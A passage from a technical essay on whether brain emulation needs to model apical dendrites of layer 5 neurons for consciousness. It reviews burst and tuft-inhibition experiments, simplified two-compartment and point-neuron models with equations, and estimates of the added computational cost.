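Tang, who worked in the same MIT laboratory as Beaulieu-Laroche, tested whether feedback to the tuft causes bursts in awake mice. Tang compared a Gabor patch, which is a small patch of stripes placed in a neuron's receptive field, with an inverse stimulus, which fills the screen with stripes but leaves the receptive field blank. Many neurons still respond to the inverse stimulus, and earlier work had shown that this response disappears when researchers inactivate higher visual areas. If feedback causes bursts, the inverse stimulus should produce a larger share of bursts than the Gabor patch.

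Tang recorded 1,158 neurons in the visual cortex of seven mice and calculated the burst fraction, the share of spikes that occurred in bursts. Of the 461 neurons whose bursts responded to Gabor patches, 303 reached a peak burst fraction within 150 milliseconds. Across these neurons, the burst fraction rose before the overall firing rate did. Simulated neurons that fired at random with the same changing rates produced fewer bursts at the start than the real neurons did, so fast firing alone does not explain the early bursts.

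Flickering random patterns gave a more precise estimate of the delay. Neurons responded after 68 milliseconds on average, about when signals from the eye first reach the visual cortex and too early for feedback from higher areas. In neurons where both bursts and single spikes responded to the patterns, the bursts came as quickly as the single spikes. Neurons whose bursts responded were also faster than those in which only single spikes did.

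Inverse stimuli did not produce a higher burst fraction than Gabor patches in any part of the response. The burst fraction was highest at the start of the response to the patch. Tang also showed a patch immediately after the matching inverse stimulus, reasoning that feedback and sensory input would then coincide. In 130 neurons, this did not increase the burst fraction, which was slightly lower than when the patch followed a full screen of stripes.

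These comparisons assume that the inverse stimulus reaches the tuft, but it may not, because much of the feedback arrives near the soma. Tang therefore inhibited the tuft directly, in two ways.

The first method used a light-driven pump that silences neurons. Tang put it into layer 5 cells and shone light on the surface of the brain, so the tufts received the most light. At full power the cells' firing rate fell by 40 percent, but the burst fraction did not change. A cell that had fired 100 spikes, 20 of them in bursts, would now fire 60, with 12 in bursts. If it needed its tuft to burst, it should have lost nearly all 20 burst spikes. The second method activated NDNF cells, the layer 1 inhibitory neurons that Francioni and colleagues had used to shrink dendritic signals in 2025. In 134 neurons from three mice, the burst fraction fell by about 20 percent, which was not significantly different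 from the fall in firing rate.

Inhibiting the tuft also affected responses to Gabor patches and to inverse stimuli about equally. Tang concludes that the tuft is not needed for most bursts in awake mice, and that feedback to deeper layers probably produces the response to inverse stimuli.

The two inhibition experiments are the strongest evidence here against the usual account of bursts, but each has a weakness. Light strong enough to cut firing by 40 percent may have acted on the somas as well as the tufts. NDNF cells also suppress other inhibitory cells deeper down, which reduces inhibition of the soma and could make up for lost apical input. Neither method certainly silences the whole tuft. The electrodes might also have missed the longest calcium spikes, because a neuron held at a high voltage for long enough stops producing ordinary output spikes. The mice were only watching a screen,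 and Tang allows that the tuft might matter more during learning or when an animal combines several senses.

Bursts can also be dendritic without depending on the tuft. Successive spikes within a burst travelled less far up the dendrite, which Tang considers consistent with the currents seen in slices. Strong sensory input might open the calcium channels around the trunk's fork without any feedback. *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers* describes simulations of whisker input to layer 5 cells. The input always changed the voltage in that zone, but in 97 percent of about 8.6 million trials it did not set off a calcium spike. The simulations represent anesthetized rats whose whiskers are moved for them, so calcium spikes may be more frequent in an exploring animal.

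For the theories of consciousness, Tang's results mainly undermine the use of bursts as a sign that context has reached a cell. They do not show that the cells were decoupled. *Burst control* makes the stronger prediction that inhibiting the distal tuft would separate sensory from contextual input and so disable conscious perception, though it concedes that such claims may seem overreaching. Tang's results do not refute this prediction, because the inhibition covered one patch of cortex and the mice had no task that would reveal what they saw.

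### Cutting the tuft off

Researchers can also remove the tuft rather than inhibit it. Liu (2026), in *Apical dendrites drive surround responses in the visual cortex*, reports an experiment in which a laser cut off the apical tufts of 32 layer 5 neurons in awake mice, with 42 intact neurons in the same fields of view for comparison. Liu (2024), in *Apical dendrites drive surround responses in visual cortex*, describes an earlier stage of the work. The laser cut only scattered cells, so the surrounding network kept working, and any change in a cut cell probably reflected the loss of its own tuft.

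Most responses to striped patterns fell only mildly, and the neurons continued to prefer the same orientations and directions of movement. Neurons that preferred small patterns were stable, but those that preferred large ones responded significantly less. In other mice, Liu imaged the synapses on the tufts and found that these neurons' tufts gathered input from a wider part of the scene.

So in at least some cells, the tuft contributes something that sensory input near the soma does not. But Liu describes this contribution as net excitation that lets a cell take in a larger area, and a point neuron could do the same by adding the apical input to its other inputs. To show that the cell needs two sites of integration, Liu would have to find that the tuft's effect depended on how active the basal dendrites were at the time.

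Other experiments suggest that the tuft does more than add. In mice, feedback from a higher visual area tends to suppress cells that represent the same part of the scene and strengthen those that represent a neighbouring part. Imaging studies that Tang reviews suggest that inverse stimuli trigger more active events in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells than other stimuli do. Tang's recordings might have missed the effect of these events if the events stayed local or inhibition cancelled them before they reached the soma.

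Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, imaged synapses and calcium together in the tufts of layer 5 cells that project out of the cortex, using mice trained to lick in a cued direction. Tuft spikes came with a rise in synaptic activity that lasted hundreds of milliseconds and was highly specific to the spiking dendrite. Francioni and colleagues (2019), by contrast, saw nearly uniform activity across the tuft. The two studies imaged different areas, and the mice in the 2026 study were performing a task. Gable and colleagues also measured the input to the tuft, which can be selective even if the calcium signal it triggers is widespread.

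### Longer dendrites in humans

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mice, but the emulation would copy a human brain. The human cortex is thicker, so its layer 5 cells have longer apical dendrites. In rats, 15 percent of a tuft signal reaches the soma, and this would fall to roughly 2 percent ($0.15 \times 0.15$) in a passive, uniform cable twice as long as the rat's dendrite.

Human dendrites also have active channels, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the problem. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues tested this directly in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018) by recording from dendrites in tissue surgically removed from patients. The far end of the human dendrite had little influence on the soma compared with that of the rat dendrite, even when it produced a dendritic spike. The human cells also fired fewer bursts. The team attributed the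 weaker coupling partly to a lower density of ion channels.

A later study weakens the contrast with rodents. In *Signature morpho-electric, transcriptomic, and dendritic properties of human layer 5 neurons* (2021), Kalmbach and colleagues used gene activity to identify the human cells that project out of the cortex, the class that determined detection in Takahashi's mice. These cells shared many electrical properties with their rodent counterparts, and the differences between species were often smaller than those between the two classes of layer 5 cell within a species. Comparing averages for human and rat layer 5 cells could therefore mislead if the samples contained different proportions of the two classes.

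Greater length doesn't always weaken the mechanism, either. Galloni, Laffere and Rancz found in *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* that, within mice, cells with shorter apical dendrites were less excitable and fired fewer bursts. The effect of length seems to depend on which channels the dendrite has and where they are.

Some human dendrites also behave in ways one would not expect from the coincidence mechanism. Hu and colleagues describe a calcium spike in human cortical dendrites that lets a single branch respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, so a second input can cancel a response that coincidence detection would strengthen. The original recordings came from cells in layers 2 and 3, which are not the cells central to DIT.

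All these human recordings come from slices, so the coupling between the tuft and the soma need not be weak in a conscious person, where neuromodulators may strengthen it. But nobody has shown that this happens in awake people, and the human slices give less reason to expect it than the rat slices did.

### An awareness signal in human hearing

People can report what they heard. When they listen for faint tones hidden in noise, the auditory cortex produces a slow response, called the auditory awareness negativity, only when they notice the tones. In *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity* (2023), Fernandez Pujol, Blundon and Dykstra simulated a patch of auditory cortex to work out which inputs could produce this response.

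They could account for the signal by adding input to the upper layers only on trials in which the person heard the tones. In the simulation, this input reached the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells and made those cells fire more. In the brain, it might come from higher cortical areas or from thalamic nuclei outside the main auditory pathway. This result fits both DIT and AA and connects them to people's reports of what they heard.

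The support is indirect, though, because different patterns of current inside the brain can produce the same signal outside the head. Such recordings mainly detect currents flowing along apical dendrites, so a model needs dendrites to calculate the signal, whatever their role in awareness. Heard and missed tones differed in the input the simulated dendrite received, and the model did not need to change how well the dendrite passed that input to the soma. A listener might miss a tone because no feedback arrived, even if dendrite and soma were fully coupled in every layer 5 cell in the auditory cortex.

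### Whether apical input makes the difference

The whisker experiments remain the best evidence that apical dendrites affect perception, but they do not support the stronger claim that perception requires apical input. Takahashi and colleagues shifted a detection threshold. In the signal detection model, with $k = 1$ as before, a mouse responds to a touch of strength $s = 1$ on 50 percent of trials. Suppressing the dendrites enough to subtract 0.5 from the evidence would cut this to 31 percent. For a strong touch with $s = 4$, the rate would fall only from 99.9 to 99.4 percent. If the real effect was purely a shift of this kind, the mice would still have noticed nearly every strong touch.

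A defender of DIT can reply that the suppression was partial and local. Researchers could test this by silencing the tufts throughout the touch areas, leaving the response to basal input intact, and then applying strong touches. DIT predicts that the mice would fail to notice even these. If they responded as usual, that would suggest that apical input helps mice detect faint stimuli but isn't necessary for all perception.

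The threshold shift also doesn't establish that the dendrite amplifies sensory input, because the model that produced these percentages adds the apical contribution to the sensory one, as a point neuron does. The evidence for a separate apical site is the calcium spikes and bursts that accompanied the licks, and Tang's results make it less certain that such bursts depend on the tuft. Nobody has yet inhibited the tuft in Tang's way during Takahashi's task. Doing so would show whether the bursts that accompany a detected touch need apical input, even though most bursts in the visual cortex do not.

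## How many compartments the mechanism needs

A model of a layer 5 cell's whole shape would need hundreds of compartments. But if the theories are right and an emulation has to reproduce coupling, a much simpler model neuron might be enough, because coupling involves only two sites.

### One apical compartment and a gate

Aru and Larkum helped to build a network of such simple cells, which *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* describes. Each of its layer 5 cells has a somatic compartment that fires output spikes and one apical compartment with its own voltage, $v_d$:

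$$C\frac{dv_d}{dt} = -l\,(v_d - v_r) + g\,f(v_d) + m\,H(t) + u_d + I_{apical}(t)$$

The first term is the leak. The function $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as the voltage passes −38 millivolts. It supplies the self-reinforcing current behind a calcium plateau, which is the model's version of the dendritic calcium spike. The pulse $H(t)$ represents an output spike travelling up from the soma, and $u_d$ is a slower current that opposes the plateau. With a steady apical current below 539 picoamperes, the compartment always returns to rest. Between 539 and 647 picoamperes, it can stay either at rest or in the plateau, and an output spike can switch it from one to the other. Above 647 picoamperes, it always ends up in the plateau.

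The plateau affects the soma without any current flowing between the two compartments. After each spike, the somatic voltage normally drops to −65 millivolts, but while $v_d$ is above −30 millivolts it drops only to −55, and the current that delays the next spike grows by less. The soma then reaches its threshold sooner and fires a burst.

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises when thalamic cells fire and decays with a time constant of 800 milliseconds, an estimate for metabotropic glutamate receptors. It sets both the probability that an output spike reaches the apical compartment and the probability that a plateau switches the soma to bursting. If the thalamic cells stop firing, the gate closes within a few seconds and the soma responds to basal input alone.

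The network is a ring of 90 of these cells, each paired with an inhibitory neuron. Each pair responds most strongly to stripes at a particular angle, which differs by two degrees between neighbours. Each of ten thalamic cells receives input from nine pyramidal cells and excites the apical compartments of the same nine.

To simulate the whisker experiments, the modellers gave part of the ring a 200-millisecond pulse of current. They defined awareness as detection of the touch, and counted the touch as detected if the pyramidal cells' total spikes over the following second exceeded a criterion chosen to keep misses and false alarms low. Exciting the apical compartments lowered the detection threshold, and inhibiting either them or the thalamus raised it, as in the mice. Inhibiting the apical compartments made plateaus harder to start, while inhibiting the thalamus mainly closed the gate, but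 both left about the same number of cells bursting.

A single apical compartment is therefore enough to reproduce these effects. But the observer only counts spikes, so cells that fired faster for some other reason would give the same result. The paper proposes that bursting makes it easier for a stimulus to start self-sustaining activity in the loops between cortex and thalamus, and it attributes awareness to the whole circuit. That fits the view that coupling triggers some other process that produces awareness.

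Munn and colleagues (2023), in *A thalamocortical substrate for integrated information via critical synchronous bursting*, varied the gate in a related network of two-compartment cells and calculated an approximate measure of integrated information from the network's activity. The measure peaked when thalamic input produced intermittent synchronous bursting, so fully opening the gate did not maximize it. A replacement neuron might therefore need a gate with intermediate settings. The result doesn't show that the network was conscious.

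### Rivalry with and without dendrites

The modellers also used their ring to simulate binocular rivalry, driving two sides of it as if each eye saw stripes of a different orientation. One side silenced the other until a slow adaptation current weakened the dominant side, and then the other took over. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* counts a side as the one perceived if it fires at least 5 spikes per second faster than its rival for more than 250 milliseconds. While a side was dominant, about half of its cells were bursting at any moment, and the gate averaged 0.88.

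With equal inputs, each percept lasted about three seconds. Weakening one input lengthened the other percept to about 6.5 seconds, while the weakened percept shortened only to about two. Strengthening both inputs made the percepts alternate faster. People show the same two patterns, which are among Levelt's laws. The preprint of *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* describes a larger network of 2,160 neurons that also followed them after the modellers retuned its connections.

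These successes say little about dendrites, because a model without any can do the same. Whyte, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal physiological model of perceptual suppression and breakthrough in visual rivalry*, use four equations that Hugh Wilson published in 2007. Each eye has a population of neurons with an average activity $E$ and a slow adaptation $H$. For the left eye, with input $L$, the equations are:

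$$\tau_E\frac{dE_L}{dt} = -E_L + \max(0,\; L + \varepsilon E_L - a E_R - g H_L)$$

$$\tau_H\frac{dH_L}{dt} = -H_L + E_L$$

The right eye has the same pair with the labels swapped. The populations excite themselves weakly ($\varepsilon$), inhibit each other strongly ($a$) and adapt with strength $g$.

In this example, both inputs are 1, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $a = 3.4$ and $g = 3$. If the left population becomes active first, its activity rises to $1/(1 - 0.05) \approx 1.05$. It then inhibits the right population by $3.4 \times 1.05 \approx 3.6$, far more than the right eye's input of 1. As adaptation builds up over about a second, the left population's activity falls towards $1/(1 + 3 - 0.05) \approx 0.25$ and its inhibition towards 0.86. The right population's input now exceeds the inhibition, so the right population becomes active and silences the left one.

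The model also extends to experiments in which a flickering pattern in one eye hides a picture shown to the other. The picture strengthens until the person sees it, then fades until they lose sight of it. People need a stronger picture to start seeing it than to keep seeing it. In Whyte, Wilson and colleagues (2025), *A Minimal Quantitative Model of Perceptual Suppression and Breakthrough in Visual Rivalry*, the equations give thresholds of about 1.03 and 0.93 for slow changes, in arbitrary units. They also predict that the picture will be hidden and visible for equally long periods, which closely matches existing human data. This match is only weak evidence for the model, because a picture that strengthens and fades at the same rate between two stable thresholds will produce equal periods whatever mechanism sets the thresholds.

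Whyte's doctoral thesis, *The Computational Neurobiology of Perceptual Awareness*, connects the two approaches by deriving a reduced neural mass model from the dynamics of the thalamocortical network. This model describes the average activity of whole populations and contains no dendrites, thalamic cells or individual neurons, so it is even coarser than a network of point neurons.

*A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* concedes that thalamic control of bursting isn't strictly necessary to model rivalry at this scale. The two-compartment cells matter when an experimenter intervenes. Injecting current into the apical compartments on one side of the ring prolonged that side's percept, and inhibiting them shortened it. The four-equation model can't represent these interventions because it has no apical compartments.

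A model can reproduce what people report without containing the mechanism that apical dendrite theories describe. Whether a simplified neuron is detailed enough depends on which of the cell's internal operations it preserves.

### Two inputs without a second compartment

The two-compartment neuron of Pastorelli and colleagues can reproduce three of the theorists' modes (apical amplification, apical isolation and apical drive) with changes to a few parameters and no further compartments. To produce apical drive, the mode proposed for dreaming, they lowered the soma's resting voltage by 5 millivolts, left the apical resting voltage alone and reduced how much each spike suppresses later firing. The soma was then further from its threshold, but the neuron's maximum firing rate rose from about 80 to over 100 spikes per second.

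They then simplified the neuron further. They held the basal current $I_s$ and the apical current $I_d$ constant for two seconds, measured the firing rate $\nu$ and repeated this for many combinations. Three flat planes fitted the results well:

$$\nu(I_s, I_d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{too little input to fire} \\ a_- I_s + b_- I_d + d_- & \text{firing without calcium spikes} \\ a_+ I_s + b_+ I_d + d_+ & \text{firing with calcium spikes} \end{cases}$$

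The ThetaPlanes function has three regions separated by straight lines. It has no voltages or compartments, but it still responds differently to apical and basal current. In the neuron it describes, apical current alone made the firing rate jump at 630 picoamperes, while basal current alone never caused a jump in the tested range.

A point neuron's steady firing rate depends on a single weighted sum, $I_s + wI_d$. On a graph of $I_s$ against $I_d$, combinations that give the same rate therefore lie on a straight line, and the lines for different rates are parallel. If a unit's lines have different slopes, no value of $w$ can make a point neuron match it.

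Schubert and Gros (2021), in *Nonlinear Dendritic Coincidence Detection for Supervised Learning*, compare a unit of this kind directly with a point neuron. With basal input $I_p$ and apical input $I_d$, its firing rate on a scale from 0 to 1 is:

$$y = \alpha\,\sigma(I_p - \theta_{p0})\,\big[1 - \sigma(I_d - \theta_d)\big] + \sigma(I_d - \theta_d)\,\sigma(I_p - \theta_{p1})$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-4x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Without apical input, the first term dominates and the rate cannot exceed $\alpha = 0.3$. With strong apical input, the second term dominates, so the rate can reach 1, and the unit needs less basal input because $\theta_{p1}$ is lower than $\theta_{p0}$. Their point neuron is $y = \sigma(I_p + I_d - \theta)$.

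With $\theta_{p0}$, $\theta_d$ and $\theta$ at 0 and, for illustration, $\theta_{p1}$ at −0.5, the two-input unit fires at 0.31 when the basal input is 1 and the apical input is −1. If the inputs are swapped, it fires at 0.12. The point neuron fires at 0.5 in both cases because its inputs sum to zero.

Schubert and Gros also tested whether this difference helps learning. They gave each unit 100 basal inputs and an apical signal to match, and strengthened basal synapses whose activity tended to rise and fall with the unit's own. Some of the basal input varied strongly but independently of the signal. The two-input unit learned to match the signal despite much stronger unrelated variation than the point neuron could tolerate.

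This unit has no spatial extent, but it doesn't add all its inputs together, so whether it is still a point neuron depends on which part of the definition matters. The argument against point neurons relied on that addition, so it does not apply here in its original form. A defender of apical dendrite theories can still object that the apical input changes the unit's output but the output never affects anything apical. The unit also has no memory, so an apical signal that arrives 5 milliseconds after an output spike has the same effect as one that arrives a minute later. ThetaPlanes has the same limits.

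To detect coincidences, the cell must keep a trace of its recent output where apical input arrives. The simplest neuron with the full mechanism therefore needs an apical variable that changes over time, two-way coupling between that variable and the soma, and a gate. A second compartment is one way to provide the variable.

| Model | Keeps the two inputs apart? | Has a changing apical state? | How the gate closes |
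|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | no | no | it has none |
| Schubert and Gros's unit | yes | no | a higher apical threshold |
| ThetaPlanes | yes | no | a different set of planes |
| Pastorelli and colleagues' neuron | yes | yes | a lower conductance between compartments |
| Cell in the ring network | yes | yes | thalamic silence |

### Matching every spike

Studies that try to copy a cell's complete output suggest that much more detail is necessary. In *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network* (2003), Poirazi, Brannon and Mel simulated a detailed pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found that a simple formula predicted its average firing rate well:

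$$y = G\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\, s\Big(\sum_{i \in j} w_i x_i\Big)\Big)$$

Each thin branch $j$ sums its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped function $s$. The cell then sums the branch outputs and applies a final function $G$. Because each step is a sum followed by a simple function, a small network of summing units can stand in for the cell, with one unit for each branch and one for the soma.

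Predicting individual spikes is harder. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of a rat's layer 5 cell, millisecond by millisecond. They needed networks five to eight layers deep, but one hidden layer was enough when they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell. This suggests that most of the difficulty came from NMDA spikes on many separate branches rather than the calcium spike that the theories emphasise.

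Even that depth partly reflects the choice of building blocks. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable parameters instead of the deep network's millions. Their unit has several internal variables that decay at different speeds, so it can track past input without layers of memoryless units. It still needed more than one such variable, which counts against replacing the cell with an ordinary point neuron.

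Human cells may be harder to match than rat cells. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2024), in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, used deep learning to compare simulated cells from the two species. The relation between input and output was significantly more complex in the human cells, mainly because of the area and branching of their dendrites and the density and strength of their NMDA receptors.

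None of these studies was designed to preserve coupling, and a copy could match a cell's spikes well without it. Suppose a cell responds 100 times, 95 times with a single spike and five times with a burst of three, for 110 spikes in total. A copy that always fired once, at the right moment, would reproduce 100 of the 110 spikes, or 91 percent, but miss every burst. Another copy might burst on all five of the right occasions but fire many of its single spikes a few milliseconds early or late. It would score worse on spike timing but preserve what matters under the theories.

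How accurate an emulation's neurons must be therefore depends on what the emulation is for. Reproducing a particular person's behaviour might require matching most spikes closely, since small errors could add up across the brain. To satisfy DIT, cells need only burst when basal and apical input coincide and stop doing so when the gate closes.

Pastorelli and colleagues show that a model can include some of the branches' behaviour without following the cell's full shape. They reduced a realistic layer 5 cell to 16 sites (eight on the basal dendrites, six in the tuft, the calcium zone and the soma), plus the points where branches join. The basal and tuft sites could produce NMDA spikes, and the model still fired a burst of three spikes when basal and apical input coincided, even though they had not readjusted the calcium zone or the soma. The average voltage at each tuft site depended mostly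 on apical input and hardly at all on basal input, and the reverse was true at the basal sites. This independence makes it easier to assign different parts of the cell to different units.

### Four point neurons in place of one cell

Each cell in the ring network is already close to a small circuit. Its two compartments exchange no current. The soma sends spikes to the apical compartment, which sends back a signal to burst. A modeller could call the apical compartment a separate neuron without changing any equation, provided the soma could still change its behaviour after each spike.

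The following circuit uses only leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. A soma unit S receives the basal input and sends the cell's output to other cells. A tuft unit T receives the apical input and a copy of each output spike. A gate unit G receives the thalamic input. A burst unit B fires only if T has just fired and G has been active recently. When B fires, it makes S fire twice more.

All four have a time constant $\tau$ of 20 milliseconds, a threshold 15 millivolts above rest and a reset to rest after each spike. With $u$ for voltage above rest, times in milliseconds and voltages in millivolts, the equations are:

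$$\tau\frac{du_S}{dt} = -u_S + R\,I_{basal}(t) + 16\,\tau\sum_{t_B}\big[\delta(t - t_B - 3) + \delta(t - t_B - 11)\big]$$

$$\tau\frac{du_T}{dt} = -u_T + A\,\tau\,\delta(t - t_A) + 7.5\,\tau\sum_{t_S}\delta(t - t_S - 5)$$

$$\tau\frac{du_G}{dt} = -u_G + R\,I_{thalamus}(t)$$

$$\tau\frac{du_B}{dt} = -u_B + 8\,h(t) + 10\,\tau\sum_{t_T}\delta(t - t_T)$$

S, T and B fire at times $t_S$, $t_T$ and $t_B$. Each $\delta$ term is a sudden jump in voltage. For example, T's voltage jumps by 7.5 millivolts 5 milliseconds after every spike in S. A volley of apical input at time $t_A$ raises T's voltage by $A$. The slow synapse from G to B has a variable $h$, which goes to 1 whenever G fires and then decays with a time constant of 800 milliseconds, as the gate does in the ring network.

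When S receives the basal pulse used earlier, 550 picoamperes for 5 milliseconds with $R = 125$ megaohms, it fires after 4.9 milliseconds. Five milliseconds later, a copy of that spike raises T by 7.5 millivolts, which is too little to make it fire. If an apical volley with $A = 10$ arrives at the same moment, T reaches 17.5 millivolts and fires. B is already 8 millivolts above rest because the gate is open, and the spike from T raises it to 18, so B fires too. S then fires again 3 and 11 milliseconds later, completing a burst of three spikes in 16 milliseconds. Copies of the last two spikes raise T to only about 12.5 millivolts, so the burst doesn't restart.

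| Input | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Basal pulse alone | one spike | one spike |
| Apical volley alone ($A = 10$) | no spike | no spike |
| Basal pulse, then apical volley | burst of three | one spike |
| Strong apical volley alone ($A = 16$) | two spikes | no spike |

The last row is a simple form of apical drive. Pastorelli and colleagues also aimed for two spikes when they chose their neuron's response to strong apical input alone. The gate closes about 0.4 seconds after G stops firing, because by then B is too low for a spike from T to bring it to threshold. Closing the gate removes the effect of apical input but leaves the response to basal input unchanged, which no single point neuron can do.

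A copy of an output spike halves the apical input that T needs, from 15 to 7.5 millivolts, much as in the cells that Larkum and colleagues recorded. With $A = 10$, the volley causes a burst if it arrives between about 1 millisecond before the output spike and 13 milliseconds after it. A shorter time constant for T would narrow this window. Because the weights were chosen to imitate the experiments, these figures show that the circuit can detect coincidences but provide no new evidence about real cells.

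### What the circuit keeps and loses

The circuit adds up the two kinds of input separately, lets output spikes affect the apical site, and has a gate that thalamic activity controls. It would still be insufficient if integration had to happen inside one cell.

The circuit simplifies the dendrite in several ways. In a real cell, apical input too weak to start a calcium spike still raises the soma's voltage slightly, but in the circuit it has no effect on S. A modeller could add weak connections from the apical inputs to S, but the gate would then have to control those too. The circuit's bursts always have the same form, while a longer calcium spike in a real cell can produce a longer burst. The circuit's gate acts only on the path down to the soma, although in the ring network the gate controls the path up as well.

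T adds up input from the whole tuft, so it responds the same way to ten inputs on one branch as to ten scattered over many. In a real tuft, the ten inputs might cause an NMDA spike only if they were clustered. Following Poirazi and colleagues, a modeller could add one unit for each branch that excites T. With several dozen branches, the replacement for one cell would grow from four units to perhaps 50 and would still consist of point neurons.

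Learning is the hardest function to preserve. Many synapses change according to the local voltage or calcium in the dendrite. Because T has its own voltage, the circuit can include a coarse version of this. A rule that depends on T's activity could strengthen apical synapses while S is silent, even with the gate closed, as the theorists suggest happens in deep sleep. But the rule would apply to the whole tuft at once. The circuit would again need a unit for each branch to strengthen the synapses on one branch but not another.

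The basal synapses on S have no access to T's voltage, but they can respond to S's bursts. Schubert and Gros also tried a rule that strengthened basal synapses when the firing rate was above 0.65, halfway between the two levels of activity, and weakened them when it was below. Their two-input unit reached the higher level only when both inputs were present. A similar rule in S would let apical input guide learning at the basal synapses.

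These rules would still miss some effects of local dendritic spikes, and a real cell also grows and removes spines. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave normally at first but later form different memories and habits than the original person would have. That would be a serious failure for anyone who wanted to preserve the person. But if DIT is right that experience depends on coupling, it would not remove experience, because the circuit would still couple basal and apical input whatever it had learned.

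## What dendritic detail adds to the cost of an emulation

If coupling needs only one extra compartment in each pyramidal cell, or a few extra point neurons, it adds little to a brain emulation's computation. Modelling every branch of every neuron could multiply the computation by about a million. The extra detail also requires data from a brain scan, and some of that data may be harder to get than the computing power.

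### The neurons alone

Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 figures for the number of arithmetic operations needed to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 operations. Izhikevich's own model, a point neuron with a second variable that lets it imitate many firing patterns, takes 13. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the ion currents behind each output spike, takes 1,200. All three figures are for a single compartment and leave out dendrites and synapses.

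A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If all of them were Izhikevich neurons, the emulation would need

$$86\times10^{9} \times 13 \times 1000 \approx 1.1\times10^{15}$$

operations for each second of brain time.

The next step requires the number of pyramidal cells in the cortex. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, put about 16 billion neurons in the human cortex. Assume that four in five are pyramidal, which makes about 13 billion, and that a second compartment costs as much as the first. The extra cost is then

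$$13\times10^{9} \times 13 \times 1000 \approx 1.7\times10^{14}$$

operations per second, or 15 percent. The percentage is simply 13 billion divided by 86 billion. Some counts put more neurons in the cortex. With 21 billion, the extra cost would be about 20 percent.

If one in five pyramidal cells is in layer 5, that layer has 2.6 billion of them. The table shows how much computation several designs require. In designs that add detail to only some cells, the rest are Izhikevich neurons. The rows with four and fifty units are for circuits of point neurons that could replace a pyramidal cell, and each unit requires 13 operations per millisecond.

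| Design | Operations per second | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons throughout | $4.3\times10^{14}$ | 0.4 |
| Izhikevich neurons throughout | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | 1 |
| Second compartment in layer 5 pyramidal cells | $1.2\times10^{15}$ | 1.03 |
| Second compartment in all pyramidal cells | $1.3\times10^{15}$ | 1.15 |
| Four units for each pyramidal cell | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | 1.45 |
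| Fifty units for each pyramidal cell | $9.4\times10^{15}$ | 8.4 |
| One Hodgkin-Huxley apical compartment in all pyramidal cells | $1.7\times10^{16}$ | 15 |
| 200 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments in layer 5 pyramidal cells | $6.3\times10^{17}$ | 560 |
| 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments in layer 5 pyramidal cells | $3.1\times10^{19}$ | 28,000 |
| 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments in every neuron | $1.0\times10^{21}$ | 920,000 |

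The 15 percent increase depends heavily on the assumption of equal computing requirements. An apical compartment has to produce a calcium spike, and if that took a full calculation of ion currents, adding one compartment per pyramidal cell would multiply the emulation's computation by 15 instead of 1.15. With a simplified calcium spike, the multiplier would fall between the two.

The gate adds very little computation if one decaying number per cell can represent it, as in the ring network. Two operations per millisecond for each pyramidal cell would add about 2 percent. An emulation would need far more computation if it had to follow the chemical reactions that metabotropic receptors start inside the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation tracking a hundred kinds of metabolite in every compartment would need $10^{25}$ operations per second.

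The figure of 10,000 compartments also comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who treat the number of synapses on a neuron as a rough guide to the number of compartments needed to model its shape accurately. Limiting this detail to layer 5 pyramidal cells would reduce the computation about 33-fold, but the emulation would still require 28,000 times as much computation as one made of point neurons.

### Adding the synapses

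A simulation also has to deliver each output spike to thousands of synapses. Let $N$ be the number of neurons, $k$ the operations each needs per second, $S$ the number of synapses, $f$ the average firing rate and $c$ the operations needed each time a spike reaches a synapse. The total is then

$$Nk + Sfc$$

If $N_p$ cells get a second compartment, the cost rises by the fraction

$$\frac{N_p\,k}{Nk + Sfc}$$

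The synapses appear only in the denominator, so the more they cost, the less the second compartment matters.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, partly because the brain's energy supply could not support a much higher one. Carlsmith assumes 1 to 100 operations per spike at each synapse. One operation is enough if the spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage, while 100 allows for the changing current through the synapse and other complications. The next table uses one spike per second and 100 trillion synapses, the number Feng and colleagues used.

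| Cost of the synapses | Operations per second for synapses | Increase from a second compartment in all pyramidal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 15% |
| 1 operation per spike | $10^{14}$ | 14% |
| 10 operations per spike | $10^{15}$ | 8% |
| 100 operations per spike | $10^{16}$ | 1.5% |
| 1 operation every millisecond, spike or no spike | $10^{17}$ | 0.2% |

The last row is for simulators that update every synapse at every step, which learning could make necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a realistic synapse to need a few changing variables, and they warn that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be like a severely confused person who cannot form new memories.

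An early simulation gives some support to the idea that synapses account for most of the computation when neurons have few compartments. In 2006, researchers used an IBM supercomputer to simulate 22 million neurons with six Hodgkin-Huxley compartments each. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, most of the computation went into the 11 billion synapses, which had three variables each. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds to simulate.

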